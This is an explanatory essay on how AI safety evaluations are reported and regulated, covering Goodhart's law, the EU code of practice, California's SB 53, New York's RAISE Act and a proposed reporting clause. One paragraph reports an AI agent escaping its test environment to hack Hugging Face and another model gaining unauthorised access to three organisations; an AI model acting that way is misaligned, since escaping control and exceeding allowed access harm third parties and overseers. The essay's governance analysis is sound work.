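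Goodhart's law concerns tests that get worse because people are trying to pass them. R-Judge's F1 score has a different flaw, since it would reward a program that always answers "unsafe" even if no developer had ever tried to do well on it. Car emissions tests are one of the clearest cases of Goodhart's law.

For decades, European carmakers measured their cars' official carbon dioxide emissions in a laboratory, by running each model on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, compared the official figures with drivers' fuel records. Real emissions were about 8% higher than the official figures in 2001 and about 40% higher by the mid-2010s.

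The test hardly changed in those years, but the rewards for a low emissions figure grew. Many countries began to tax cars according to their official emissions, and in 2009 the EU set binding targets for carmakers. The rules allowed manufacturers to choose favourable tyres, test in a warm room, start with a full battery and declare a figure up to 4% below the measured one. Engineers also had reason to prefer technology that suited the test. Cars stood still for about a quarter of it, so a system that switches off the engine when the car stops saved more fuel in the laboratory than on a motorway.

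Volkswagen went much further, with a different pollutant, nitrogen oxides. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that recognised an emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software fully switched on the nitrogen oxide controls only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and in 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States. The case began when researchers at West Virginia University put measuring equipment in the cars and drove them on the road.

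In 2017 the EU began introducing a more realistic laboratory test, which reduced the gap between official and real-world carbon dioxide emissions. The ICCT estimated that the gap was about 8% in 2018 but had grown to about 14% by 2022. A better laboratory test alone would not have stopped Volkswagen, whose software could have been programmed to detect the new test too. For nitrogen oxides, the EU added tests on the road.

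### Honest reliance and deliberate gaming

The same distinction matters for AI. A developer that reports BBQ accuracy because everyone else does may sincerely believe it measures bias. That developer needs evidence of what the test measures, and a better test if one exists. Heavy penalties would be unfair and might persuade it to publish nothing, as some employers in New York did. A developer that runs ten tests and hides nine already knows the published score is too high, so more research on validity won't change its behaviour. The useful remedies in that case are records of every attempt, outside tests that the developer can't predict, and penalties for hiding results.

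Many cases fall between the two. The carmakers that chose favourable tyres knew what they were doing, but the rules allowed it. Ren and colleagues describe similar grey areas in AI, where people may label work as safety research because a well-known safety team wrote it, or because the label helps with a grant application. Outsiders can seldom prove what a developer intended, but they can more easily establish what it did, such as how many versions it tested and whether it already had worse results from a stronger test when it published the better ones.

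### What popular tests are good for

Popular tests have advantages, starting with cost. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten well-chosen questions could reproduce a model's score on several safety benchmarks, which reduced the cost of testing by 97% to 99%. A small company or a university can afford that, and a developer can repeat the test daily while training a model. If the refusal rate falls from 98% to 80% overnight, an engineer should find out why, even if the test is a poor measure of overall safety.

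Because many developers use the same public tests, outsiders can also compare models and find faults in the tests. Desai and colleagues could study BBQ, and OpenAI could examine SWE-bench Verified, because the questions were public. A private test that a developer designed for its own product might have worse faults that nobody else would discover. Comparisons over time are useful too, as long as models haven't trained on the questions and scores aren't close to the maximum. Researchers could see the gap between laboratory and road emissions grow because carmakers had used much the same test for many years.

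The International Network considers automated tests particularly valuable as a baseline or for screening, with people reviewing the results from time to time. Screening works best when testers know which result would settle the question. If a model readily explains how to build a bomb in a simple test, its safeguards have failed and the developer doesn't need a more sophisticated test, but if it refuses, someone still has to try more sophisticated ways of asking.

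For dangerous abilities, a low score is more informative than a high one. A model that can't solve basic hacking exercises, even when testers seriously try to help it, is unlikely to break into a well-defended network. The developer can therefore reserve the test with $100,000 software flaws for models that pass the basic one. This saved a lot of money when most models failed. The strongest models now pass the public tests, so a developer that stops there leaves out the harder test its model needs.

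## What do reporting rules now require, and what do they let through?

A developer that relies on an easy public test may still have to report it. Four sets of rules cover testing of the most advanced models: a European code of practice, a law in California, a law in New York that takes effect in January 2027, and a voluntary framework from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. One way to compare them is by the weakest test that would satisfy each one.

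A hypothetical developer wants to show that its new model gives no dangerous help with biology. It gives the model 200 multiple-choice questions from a public test. The model answers 130, getting 104 right, and refuses the other 70, which the developer counts as wrong. The score is 104/200, or 52%. Experts average 60% on the same questions, so the developer reports that its model knows less than an expert and can't give dangerous help.

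This is poor evidence. The model was right on 80% of the questions it answered, so someone who got round its refusals might have a model that beats the experts. Choosing one of four answers is also different from helping someone work out why an experiment failed. The test is public, but that matters less here because a model that had seen the answers in training would score higher and look more dangerous.

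### What the EU code requires

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way to meet the duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has to show that it complies by other means. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties began on 2 August 2025 and the European Commission could enforce them a year later. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

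The code's chapter on safety and security, which anyone can read on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, requires a Model Report for each model. The provider must normally give it to the EU's AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The report has to contain

- all evaluation results that are relevant to understanding the systemic risks,
- an account of how testers ran and scored each evaluation and how they drew out the model's best performance,
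- at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation,
- any available reports from outside evaluators, and
- a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, with the conditions under which it would no longer hold.

Providers generally have to update the reports on their most capable models every six months. The public gets only a summary, and only where publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

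Appendix 3 of the chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the results are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting and free from methodological flaws. A provider might show this with a large enough sample, repeated runs under different conditions, and precautions against training on the test questions. It might show external validity by documenting how the test differs from the real world. Reproducibility means others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

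Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) had proposed these three qualities, along with a fourth, for evaluations in the EU when no standards for them existed. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) then listed practices that might promote the three, from test design to documentation. A provider can use that list to work out what the terms mean in practice, but the code doesn't require it to.

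### How far the biology test would get in Europe

The developer's test would not meet the code as it stands. The code requires testers to get at least as much out of the model as potential misusers could, so the developer can't treat a refusal as evidence that the model lacks the knowledge if an attacker could get round it. The Model Report must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the model at its full ability. The developer must also do some open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour, and must normally bring in qualified independent evaluators.

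Now suppose the developer runs the same test properly. It uses a version of the model without safeguards, tries several prompts, repeats each run and gives the AI Office its code. This time the model scores 58%, still just below the experts. The developer notes that real users ask open questions instead of choosing from four answers, spends a week testing the model in open-ended conversations, and hires an outside firm to check its work. It concludes that the risk is acceptable.

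This version can plausibly claim internal validity and reproducibility. Its external validity is doubtful, but the developer can point out that it documented how the test differs from real use, as the code suggests. The underlying problem is construct validity, because the test measures recall and the developer draws a conclusion about practical help. The code never uses that term. Its closest requirement is that methods be "appropriate for the model and the systemic risk", where "appropriate" means suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing that risk.

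The AI Office could therefore reject the test as inappropriate. It could also argue that the test isn't "state of the art", which the code defines as the forefront of research and technology, beyond accepted best practice. Anthropic has had teams of people work through research scenarios with its model, so a multiple-choice test is not at the forefront. These are strong arguments, but somebody at the AI Office has to make them. The five random examples would help, because an official who saw five questions, each answered with a single letter, would quickly see what was missing.

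The developer also sets its own limits. For biological weapons and three other named risks, the code requires it to define measurable levels of risk in terms of what the model can do, including at least one level the model hasn't reached, and to justify how it uses them. "Scores above the expert average on a multiple-choice test" is measurable and describes an ability, so the developer could use that weak test to define a dangerous level and then show that its model scores below it.

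### The easier route for less able models

The code requires less of providers for a "similarly safe or safer model". A provider compares the new model with a reference model on light-weight benchmarks of general ability and of the particular risk. The new model qualifies if it scores no higher, apart from a negligible margin or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. It must also have no materially different way to cause harm and no known difference from the reference model that would materially increase the risk. The provider then doesn't need an independent external evaluation for that risk. If the model qualifies for every risk, the provider doesn't need to make six-monthly updates either.

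Here the multiple-choice test might provide much of the evidence. If the reference model scored 58% and a smaller new model scores 50%, that is reasonable evidence that the new one knows less biology, though the two could still differ in how well they guide a person through a task. The code requires the benchmarks to be at least state of the art and the provider to explain in its Model Report why the model qualifies.

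The quality of the comparison depends on the reference model. Usually this model has been through the full assessment, but the code also accepts one that was on the market before the code was published in July 2025, as long as the provider knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think it too risky. A provider could therefore avoid outside testing of a new model because it resembles an old one that nobody had fully assessed. This makes little difference for the most advanced models, because they are far more capable than the models of mid-2025, so providers can't use those older models as references.

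### What California's law requires

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. According to the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must publish a framework describing how they assess "catastrophic risk", meaning roughly a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of the assessments carried out under the framework, their results, and how far third-party evaluators were involved. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use of their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

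The biology test would easily satisfy the reporting rules, even in its original form, which counts refusals as wrong answers. The developer writes in its framework that it measures biological risk with a public multiple-choice test and uses the average expert score as its threshold. It then runs the test and publishes a sentence saying that the model scored below experts. The law doesn't require it to justify its choice of test, describe how it handled refusals or show any answers. Developers are "encouraged, but not required" to make their disclosures match industry best practice.

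The test doesn't fit the law's definition of catastrophic risk very well. That definition includes "expert-level assistance" in creating a biological weapon but excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. The answers to a public biology test are mostly that kind of information, so the developer could comply without measuring the help that the law covers.

The law does prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Saying "The model scored 52% on this test" is safe, but saying "The model can't give dangerous help" is riskier, particularly if the developer had run a better test and got a worrying result. But developers have to summarise only the assessments they run under their framework, so a careful developer could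 leave the better test out of the framework, publish the 52% score and let readers infer that the model can't give dangerous help.

Reporting rules may discourage developers from promising demanding tests. A developer must comply with the framework it publishes, so if it promises an expensive study with human participants and skips it, it breaks the law. Promising only a multiple-choice test carries almost no such risk. A developer can change its framework later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

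The legislature declared in the same law that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary. Reporting is now mandatory, but the law doesn't standardise the tests. This omission was largely deliberate. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and an analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as taking a "very light-touch approach" centred on transparency. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that transparency alone is insufficient. The biology example suggests that the law doesn't guarantee much transparency either, since readers may not be able to recognise a bad test from a one-sentence summary.

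### New York and the OECD

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". To address this, the amendments brought the act into line with California's law, which is no more specific about tests. Hochul signed the amended version in March 2026.

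Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that New York's amended RAISE Act closely follows California's law, with a few important differences. Developers will have to publish their risk frameworks, file disclosures and report safety incidents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. The multiple-choice test will probably be enough in New York too, at least at first. But the act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, and the department might use it to specify what a summary of an assessment must contain. If it did, developers that operate in both states would probably write one report to meet the stricter requirement.

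Since 2025, companies have been able to use the OECD's Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework to describe how they identify and manage risks. Those that take part can choose whether to mention the multiple-choice test. Because the framework is voluntary, a company can run no evaluations at all without violating it.

| | Who receives the results | Must the developer justify the test? | When it applies | Would the biology test be enough? |
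|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | AI Office, with a public summary where necessary | Yes, as part of justifying the risk | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Not as it stands, but possibly if well run |
| SB 53 | The public, in summary | No | Since January 2026 | Yes |
| RAISE Act | The public and the state | Probably not, unless the state adds rules | From January 2027 | Probably |
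| Hiroshima framework | The public | No | Since 2025, voluntary | Yes |

### What has happened so far

Published reports often lacked detail before these rules, and there is little sign yet that the rules have changed this. A 2026 comparison by Reuel and colleagues found that developers left out the settings needed to repeat their tests. The confidential reports to the AI Office may well contain more detail, since the code requires it, but outsiders can't check.

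Practice varies between companies and between tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' practices with the code's requirements for drawing out a model's abilities. These practices included flexible limits on how much text a model could use in cybersecurity tests, and allowing five attempts per task in biology tests. The developer that used multiple-choice questions took no such measures.

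SecureBio, an outside evaluator, had access to a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards, which is the sort of access the code calls for. But it had only 18 days, short of the 20 business days (about four weeks) that the code gives as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods. The 20 days are not a fixed minimum, and an experienced tester with its questions ready may need less time. Still, a developer could easily treat a short evaluation by an outside firm as enough.

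Companies can also repeat the code's terms in their frameworks without adding much detail. METR's (2025) framework document, which is based on the code, includes a promise to maintain "scientific standards for internal validity, external validity, and reproducibility". A company could copy that line and still use the multiple-choice test. However, the code requires only a high-level description in the framework and leaves the detail to the Model Report.

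The EU has begun to enforce its rules. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler adds that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that the requests went to dozens of companies.

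OpenAI and Anthropic came under closer scrutiny after two incidents in the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the Commission could question a developer's tests of a finished model but would have less power over accidents during development.

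According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked both companies for more information in November, including how they had changed their risk assessments. Because these questions followed accidents that had already been in the news, they don't show whether the AI Office would object to a weak biology test from a company that hadn't had an accident.

That depends partly on whether the office has enough people to read the reports closely. The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They warned that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify claims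 such as evaluation results. They also wanted the Commission to be ready to follow its requests with its own evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

### Why leave the wording loose?

The EU code's drafters had good reasons not to name particular tests. If they had made the public multiple-choice test the official biology test in July 2025, the imagined developer could now run it, report the score and fully comply. A phrase like "state of the art" becomes more demanding as methods improve, without an amendment to the code. Providers must also update a Model Report if better evaluation methods, or new doubts about an old test's external validity, materially undermine their case that the risk is acceptable.

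Loose wording also leaves room for better methods. The code's introductory principles say that providers should get recognition for achieving equal or better safety by other, more efficient means. A developer that found a cheaper and more accurate way to measure how much a model helps with dangerous tasks could use it at once. The same principles allow a less advanced method where it can conclusively rule out a risk. If a model without safeguards did no better than guessing on basic biology, despite serious attempts to draw out its knowledge, a long study with human participants would probably be a waste of money.

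Regulators can add detail later. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study published in October, examines how to interpret the code's rules on who in a company is responsible for risk, and includes a detailed checklist. Similar guidance on Appendix 3 could state that testing a model's recall of facts is not enough to show that it gives no practical help. The AI Office has already held a workshop on another part of the appendix, the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators.

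This defence is convincing for Europe as long as the AI Office uses its powers. The code gives the office all the relevant results, a justification it can challenge and a standard that rises over time. But if nobody challenges a weak justification, "appropriate" will come to mean whatever providers normally do. The code's definition of best practice makes this more likely, since it refers to what providers accept as best.

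The defence works less well for California, whose law has no equivalent of "state of the art" or "appropriate" that an agency could enforce against a weak test. The law does provide for an annual review, beginning by January 2027, to keep its definitions up to date with technology and scientific literature. But the review covers the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine which companies have to report, not what counts as an assessment.

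## How can a reporting requirement be written so that a weak test does not satisfy it?

Suppose a legislature starts with only this clause: "The developer shall report the results of its safety evaluations." The multiple-choice biology test would satisfy it. The developer could report that its model scored 52% and experts averaged 60%, and leave readers to conclude that the model is safe.

Eight additions would make the clause much harder to satisfy with a weak test. Most of them appear in recent voluntary guidance. The most detailed guidance is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard with 28 criteria for how a model report should describe its chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society before setting the criteria. The July 2026 guidance from the International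 Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science explains how to choose and run automated tests, but not how to interpret the results. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), discusses what testers should disclose and what they should withhold. *Evaluation Cards*, by Reuel and colleagues, is a format for collecting published results in one place.

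### What the test is meant to show

The first addition requires the developer to state the claim that each evaluation supports. The developer has to write something like "The model can't give dangerous help with biology", which a critic can dispute, rather than publish "52%" and let readers infer what it means. A developer that reports a test only because its rivals do may also struggle to say what the test shows. The International Network wants testers to define what they are measuring before they run a test, and to acknowledge which aspects of it they leave out.

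A developer can write the claim in one sentence, with perhaps an hour of a lawyer's help. But the developer can also get round the requirement to state a claim by claiming very little, for example "The model knows less biology than an expert." That may be true, but nobody can tell from it whether the model is dangerous.

The second addition therefore requires a description of the harm and the setting in which it could occur. McCaslin and colleagues want reports to describe the kind of person who might misuse the model, the route to harm, and the ability that would make the model useful. One of their examples is a small group with about $15,000, whose members have at most an undergraduate degree in science and whose main obstacle is laboratory technique. ISED adds that readers need to know how people would use the model, because someone who asks a question once may get a different answer from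 someone who rewords it hundreds of times.

Once the developer has described those novices, it can't rely on the comparison with experts. If science undergraduates average 40% on the test, a model that scores 52% does better than the average novice it might help.

A developer could still choose a harm that suits its test, such as one in which a professional biologist seeks better advice than her colleagues can give. The rule should therefore list the harms that every developer must address, as the EU code does for four risks. Describing a harm properly requires specialists, but a company can reuse the description for many tests and models.

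The third addition, a reason why the test bears on the claim, deals with substitution most directly. To get full marks under STREAM, a report must briefly justify each test and mention any major limitation. The International Network also wants a comparison with existing tests of similar qualities. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of language model benchmarks, ends its list of eight recommendations with "Justify construct validity".

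A reasonable argument for a multiple-choice test is that a model that does badly on an easy test would probably also be a poor laboratory adviser. McCaslin and colleagues call the score below which this holds a "rule-out" threshold, and in their example it is 60%, the average score of science undergraduates. A model that scores higher isn't necessarily dangerous, but it needs further testing. The developer of the biology test could use the same argument to show that its model can't give expert-level advice, but not that it can't help novices. A good clause should accept an easy test as evidence only for the claims it can support.

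However, anyone can use a language model to write a plausible justification in seconds. It would help to make the developer name the strongest test it knows of and explain why it didn't use it. For example, it might write: "We could have watched novices attempt a harmless procedure with and without the model, but this would have delayed the release by four months." A regulator could then decide whether four months is too long. STREAM has a similar criterion for reports that don't compare the model with people. Developers must explain why they left out the comparison, and the report gets full marks only if they support the explanation, for instance with a rough estimate of the cost. Good evidence is harder to produce than a plausible reason and may require research, such as checking whether models that do better on the test also help people more in a laboratory.

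### Which model, and how hard the testers tried

The fourth addition covers the test conditions. Under STREAM, a report must state whether the tested version is the one the company released, which safeguards were active, and how testers prompted the model. For full marks, it must also give details such as the limits on the model's time or text. If refusals affected the result, the report should state by how much. This would disclose the 70 refusals in the biology test, so the developer could no longer present them as the model's ignorance.

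A long list of techniques can create a false impression of effort. One model answer from McCaslin and colleagues mentions 47 ways of getting round safeguards and 240 hours of work. Figures like these are useful, but 47 variations on one weak trick may achieve little more than the trick itself, and only someone who can see the techniques can tell whether they are variations of this kind.

Reporting the settings takes little effort, because the testers already have them. Elicitation takes far more. Another of the model answers describes six researchers working for eight weeks.

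Careful elicitation also leaves fewer questions for the final score. Testers who keep adjusting a prompt until the model does well may fit the prompt to the questions they are using. The International Network therefore wants them to adjust prompts on one set of questions and take the final score from another. As a rule of thumb, it suggests putting 70–80% of the questions in the first set and 20–30% in the second. Suppose the developer tests a version of its model that has no safeguards. It adjusts the prompts on 150 of its 200 questions, and the model gets 29 of the remaining 50 right, or 58%.

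### Every test, including the bad results

The fifth addition requires the developer to report every evaluation it planned and every run, so that it can't publish only the best of ten attempts or drop an evaluation that went badly. The International Network wants testers to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why. STREAM requires the number of runs behind each score, and either results under different conditions or a statement that no other conditions were tested. But most of its criteria apply only to the tests in the report, so a developer could leave out its most worrying test and still score well.

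The usual remedy is *preregistration*, which means recording the plan before collecting any data. The International Network describes it as best practice. Testers write the plan and a draft report, and get both approved, before setting up the model for testing. Reuel and colleagues' *Evaluation Cards*, which draws on published material, leaves out such plans and refers to preregistration systems instead.

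A developer could cheat by running a test privately and registering it only if the result is good, or by labeling a bad run as debugging. An authority can make both harder by requiring registration before the developer has finished training the model, and by giving inspectors access to the logs. The reporting burden depends on how the rule defines a run. Developers may test a model every day while they train it, and readers don't want hundreds of those results. The rule could therefore require full results for registered evaluations and only a count of the other runs.

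### Registration and checklists in clinical trials

Medicine has much longer experience with both preregistration and reporting checklists. In a randomised clinical trial, researchers assign patients by chance to a treatment or a comparison group and measure outcomes such as pain or deaths. If they measure 20 outcomes, on average one will show a "significant" effect at the usual 5% level even if the treatment does nothing. Researchers are therefore supposed to name their main outcome in a public registry beforehand. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required registration before the first patient joins. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two well-known checklists, SPIRIT for the plan of a trial and CONSORT for the published report. An extension of CONSORT for medical AI adds 14 items on subjects such as the version of the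 algorithm.

Many researchers changed their outcomes anyway. In 2009 Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues compared 323 published trials with the registries and found that fewer than half were adequately registered. Of the 147 that were, 31% showed a discrepancy between the registered and published outcomes. Mathieu's team could judge the effect of the discrepancy in 23 trials, and in 19 of them it favoured a statistically significant result.

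A later project, COMPare, led by Ben Goldacre at the University of Oxford, checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals. Only nine had reported their outcomes as planned. The trials left out 354 planned outcomes and added 357 new ones without saying so. All five journals had endorsed CONSORT, which requires authors to disclose such changes. COMPare sent letters about the other 58 trials to the journals, which published 23 of the letters.

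Registration may still have helped. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large trials on heart disease funded by the US government. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of 25 published later, when registration had become normal. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the difference. The evidence on checklists is positive but weaker. A 2012 Cochrane review found more complete reporting on 25 measures in journals that endorsed CONSORT than in journals that didn't, but the difference was statistically significant for only five.

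Registries and checklists did not stop researchers from changing outcomes, but they allowed COMPare to count the changes. An AI authority would need to have someone make the same comparison routinely, and to penalize unexplained differences. A developer could also run a benchmark in secret before registering it, since a run can take only an afternoon. Researchers can't easily do this with a large trial, which takes years and involves hundreds of patients. Preregistration of AI tests therefore works best if an outside body holds the questions or controls access to the model.

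Access to the underlying records would also help. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites findings that results are more reproducible in journals that require data sharing. Still, about a quarter of articles in fields that require data and code sharing contain non-trivial coding errors. Sharing doesn't prevent these errors, but it lets other people find them.

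### How uncertain the result is

The sixth addition requires a measure of uncertainty. ISED proposes that almost all evaluations should come with a confidence interval, roughly the range of scores to expect if the testers repeated the test with other questions of the same kind. For a score of 58% on n questions, an approximate 95% interval is

0.58 ± 1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42 / n)

The interval around the model's 58% score runs from 44% to 72% with the 50 questions that the developer kept for its final score, and would run from 51% to 65% with all 200. Both ranges include the experts' average of 60%, so the developer has not shown that its model knows less than experts. It would need about 2,340 questions to separate 58% from 60%, assuming the experts' average is exact, but an expert average can be uncertain too. In a STREAM example, 15 experts average 62%, with an interval from 52% to 72%.

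Calculating an interval takes almost no work, but writing 2,000 more good questions would be expensive, so a developer might run the same 200 questions a hundred times to get a narrower interval. That interval would show how much the model's answers vary from run to run, not how well it would do on other questions. STREAM lets the tester choose the uncertainty measure, so a legal clause should be more specific.

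### What would have changed the decision

The seventh addition requires the developer to state which results would have led to a different decision. This prevents the developer from seeing the score first and then explaining why it is acceptable. Zvi Mowshowitz asked what number in Anthropic's biology exercise would have led to the opposite conclusion. Under this requirement, the report would include that number.

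STREAM requires the report to state what evidence could have changed its conclusion and, for full marks, whether the developer had registered this beforehand. In one example, a company gives the British and American AI institutes a list of five warning signs before testing begins. The signs include a score above the expert average on at least two benchmarks and an improvement of at least 30 percentage points in novices' performance. The company will move the model to a higher risk level if at least three of the five occur.

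A precise rule like this could still be too lenient. The risk level would stay the same even if novices improved by 50 points, provided only one other warning sign occurred. A developer could also promise to reconsider only if its model scored above 95%. The clause should therefore require developers to justify the threshold as well as state it. The main drawback for developers is lost flexibility, since testing may reveal something nobody had thought of. McCaslin and colleagues allow developers to change their interpretation after registering it, as long as they disclose the change.

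The eighth addition covers known gaps. Without it, a report can describe ten tests in detail and never mention that nobody tested the model in Chinese or with laboratory software. ISED wants testers to disclose limitations and conflicts of interest. STREAM requires reports to mention notable disagreements and how long the safety team had to consider the results before release. In its example, three of eight team members object to the risk rating, for three different reasons, and outside experts then review the dispute.

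Developers asked to disclose gaps in their testing could answer with a standard sentence such as "No evaluation can cover every risk." A more useful requirement would ask them to list each gap separately, with the harm it might hide and the test that would close it. But an honest list could help someone sue the company, and fear of lawsuits discouraged employers in New York from publishing audits. A legislature could reduce this fear by specifying that an admitted gap is not in itself evidence of negligence.

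### The full clause

With all eight additions, the clause might read as follows:

1. Before it finishes training a model, the developer shall register with the authority, for each risk on the authority's list,
   - the claim it intends to make about the model,
   - who might cause or suffer the harm, and in what setting,
   - each evaluation it plans, why that evaluation bears on the claim, and the strongest alternative it knows of, with its reason for not using it, and
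   - which results would lead it to a different decision, and why.
2. In its model report, the developer shall repeat the registered information and state
   - which version it tested, with which safeguards, how often the model refused, and what effort the testers made to bring out its best performance,
   - the result of every registered evaluation, including any it abandoned, the number of other runs, and every departure from the plan,
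   - how much each result might differ on other questions of the same kind, and how uncertain any comparison is, and
   - what the evaluations did not cover, what harm each gap might conceal, and any notable disagreement about the results.
3. The developer may withhold details from the public if they would help someone to cause harm or would spoil a test. It shall give those details to the authority or an independent evaluator, which shall publish a statement on whether they support the report.
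4. The authority may reject an evaluation that does not adequately support the claim, and require another.

The fourth paragraph is necessary because a developer could satisfy the first three by describing a weak test perfectly. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can likewise meet every criterion of their STREAM standard even if its evaluations are badly flawed, as long as it gives readers the information they need to see the flaws. Under the full clause, the authority could tell the developer of the biology test, before it finished training the model, that the test can't support a claim about novices.

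STREAM's scoring system shows how an outsider might check such a report. For each criterion, the report gets 1 point if it contains all or most of the required information, half a point if it meets a stated minimum, and otherwise nothing. Six criteria apply only to tests with open-ended answers and two only to tests without a human comparison, so the other 20 would apply to the biology test. If its report satisfied 19 of them but didn't state which version of the model the developer had tested, it would score 95%, but nobody could tell whether the results applied to the product on sale. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it satisfies all the criteria.

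The reporting itself need not take long. McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences could cover many of their criteria, and they provide a three-page template. Even so, the full clause would be excessive for a bookshop's chatbot. ISED suggests that the amount of disclosure should depend on the system's risks and likely impact.

### What commenters wanted from NIST

The US government has drafted its own voluntary guide, AI 800-2, which covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft came out on 30 January 2026 and was open for comment until 31 March. The guide was still a draft when the International Network cited it in July, and NIST doesn't appear to have finished it since.

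NIST said it didn't plan to publish the comments, so the known ones come from organisations that published their own and may not be typical. In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other civil society groups welcomed the draft but found that it gave too little guidance on discrimination. The alliance had tried the draft on language models that recommend homes, checking for racial steering, in which buyers of different races see homes in different neighbourhoods. It concluded that testers make the most important decisions at the start, when they choose what to measure, and that even a well-run test can miss the worst harms.

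NFHA wanted testers in areas such as housing and employment to check whether a model treats people differently when only a protected trait changes, and whether outcomes differ between groups. Testers should also document whether a benchmark can detect such differences. It would be useful to require this documentation in the third addition, because a fairness benchmark made of general questions about stereotypes might reveal nothing about which homes a model recommends.

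The letter also describes problems with automated scoring. Staff who read the raw data found invented facts and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed. A provider can also withdraw the model that marks the answers, so testers need a plan for replacing it. The groups asked for human review, field tests and monitoring after release as well as benchmarks. They also asked for advice on what to do when a test reveals harm. Some of these requests go beyond the scope of a guide to automated benchmarks, but a reporting clause could easily require the developer to state how it responded to a bad result.

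Other comments were narrower. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asked NIST to consider certification and readers without technical training, because insurers and regulators increasingly use test results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presented findings on the reliability of AI agents.

NIST said from the start that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective and that it expected to write guides to other kinds of evaluation. On 24 November 2026, it published a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, about how much a system improves what people can do. Uplift is closer to the question the biology test fails to answer, but the draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

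### Should the rule name a test?

The clause above states purposes and lets the developer choose the tests. Naming a specific test would make results easier to compare, but developers could train their models to do well on it, and it might soon become too easy for newer models.

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from August, takes the idea of stated purposes furthest. It describes a four-stage method by which an organisation builds a customised assessment from its own objectives. That suits the variety of AI systems, and it could help a hospital check whether a product meets its needs. As a legal requirement, however, it would let an organisation leave fairness out of its objectives and then carry out a thorough assessment that does not test for it. The law should therefore set the purposes, even if the developer chooses the tests.

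A compromise is to name a test but let developers use another if they justify the choice. British listed companies have followed a similar rule for corporate governance, "comply or explain", since the 1990s, and the regulator has often criticised their explanations as vague. In AI, developers whose models do badly on the named test would have the strongest motive to use a different one.

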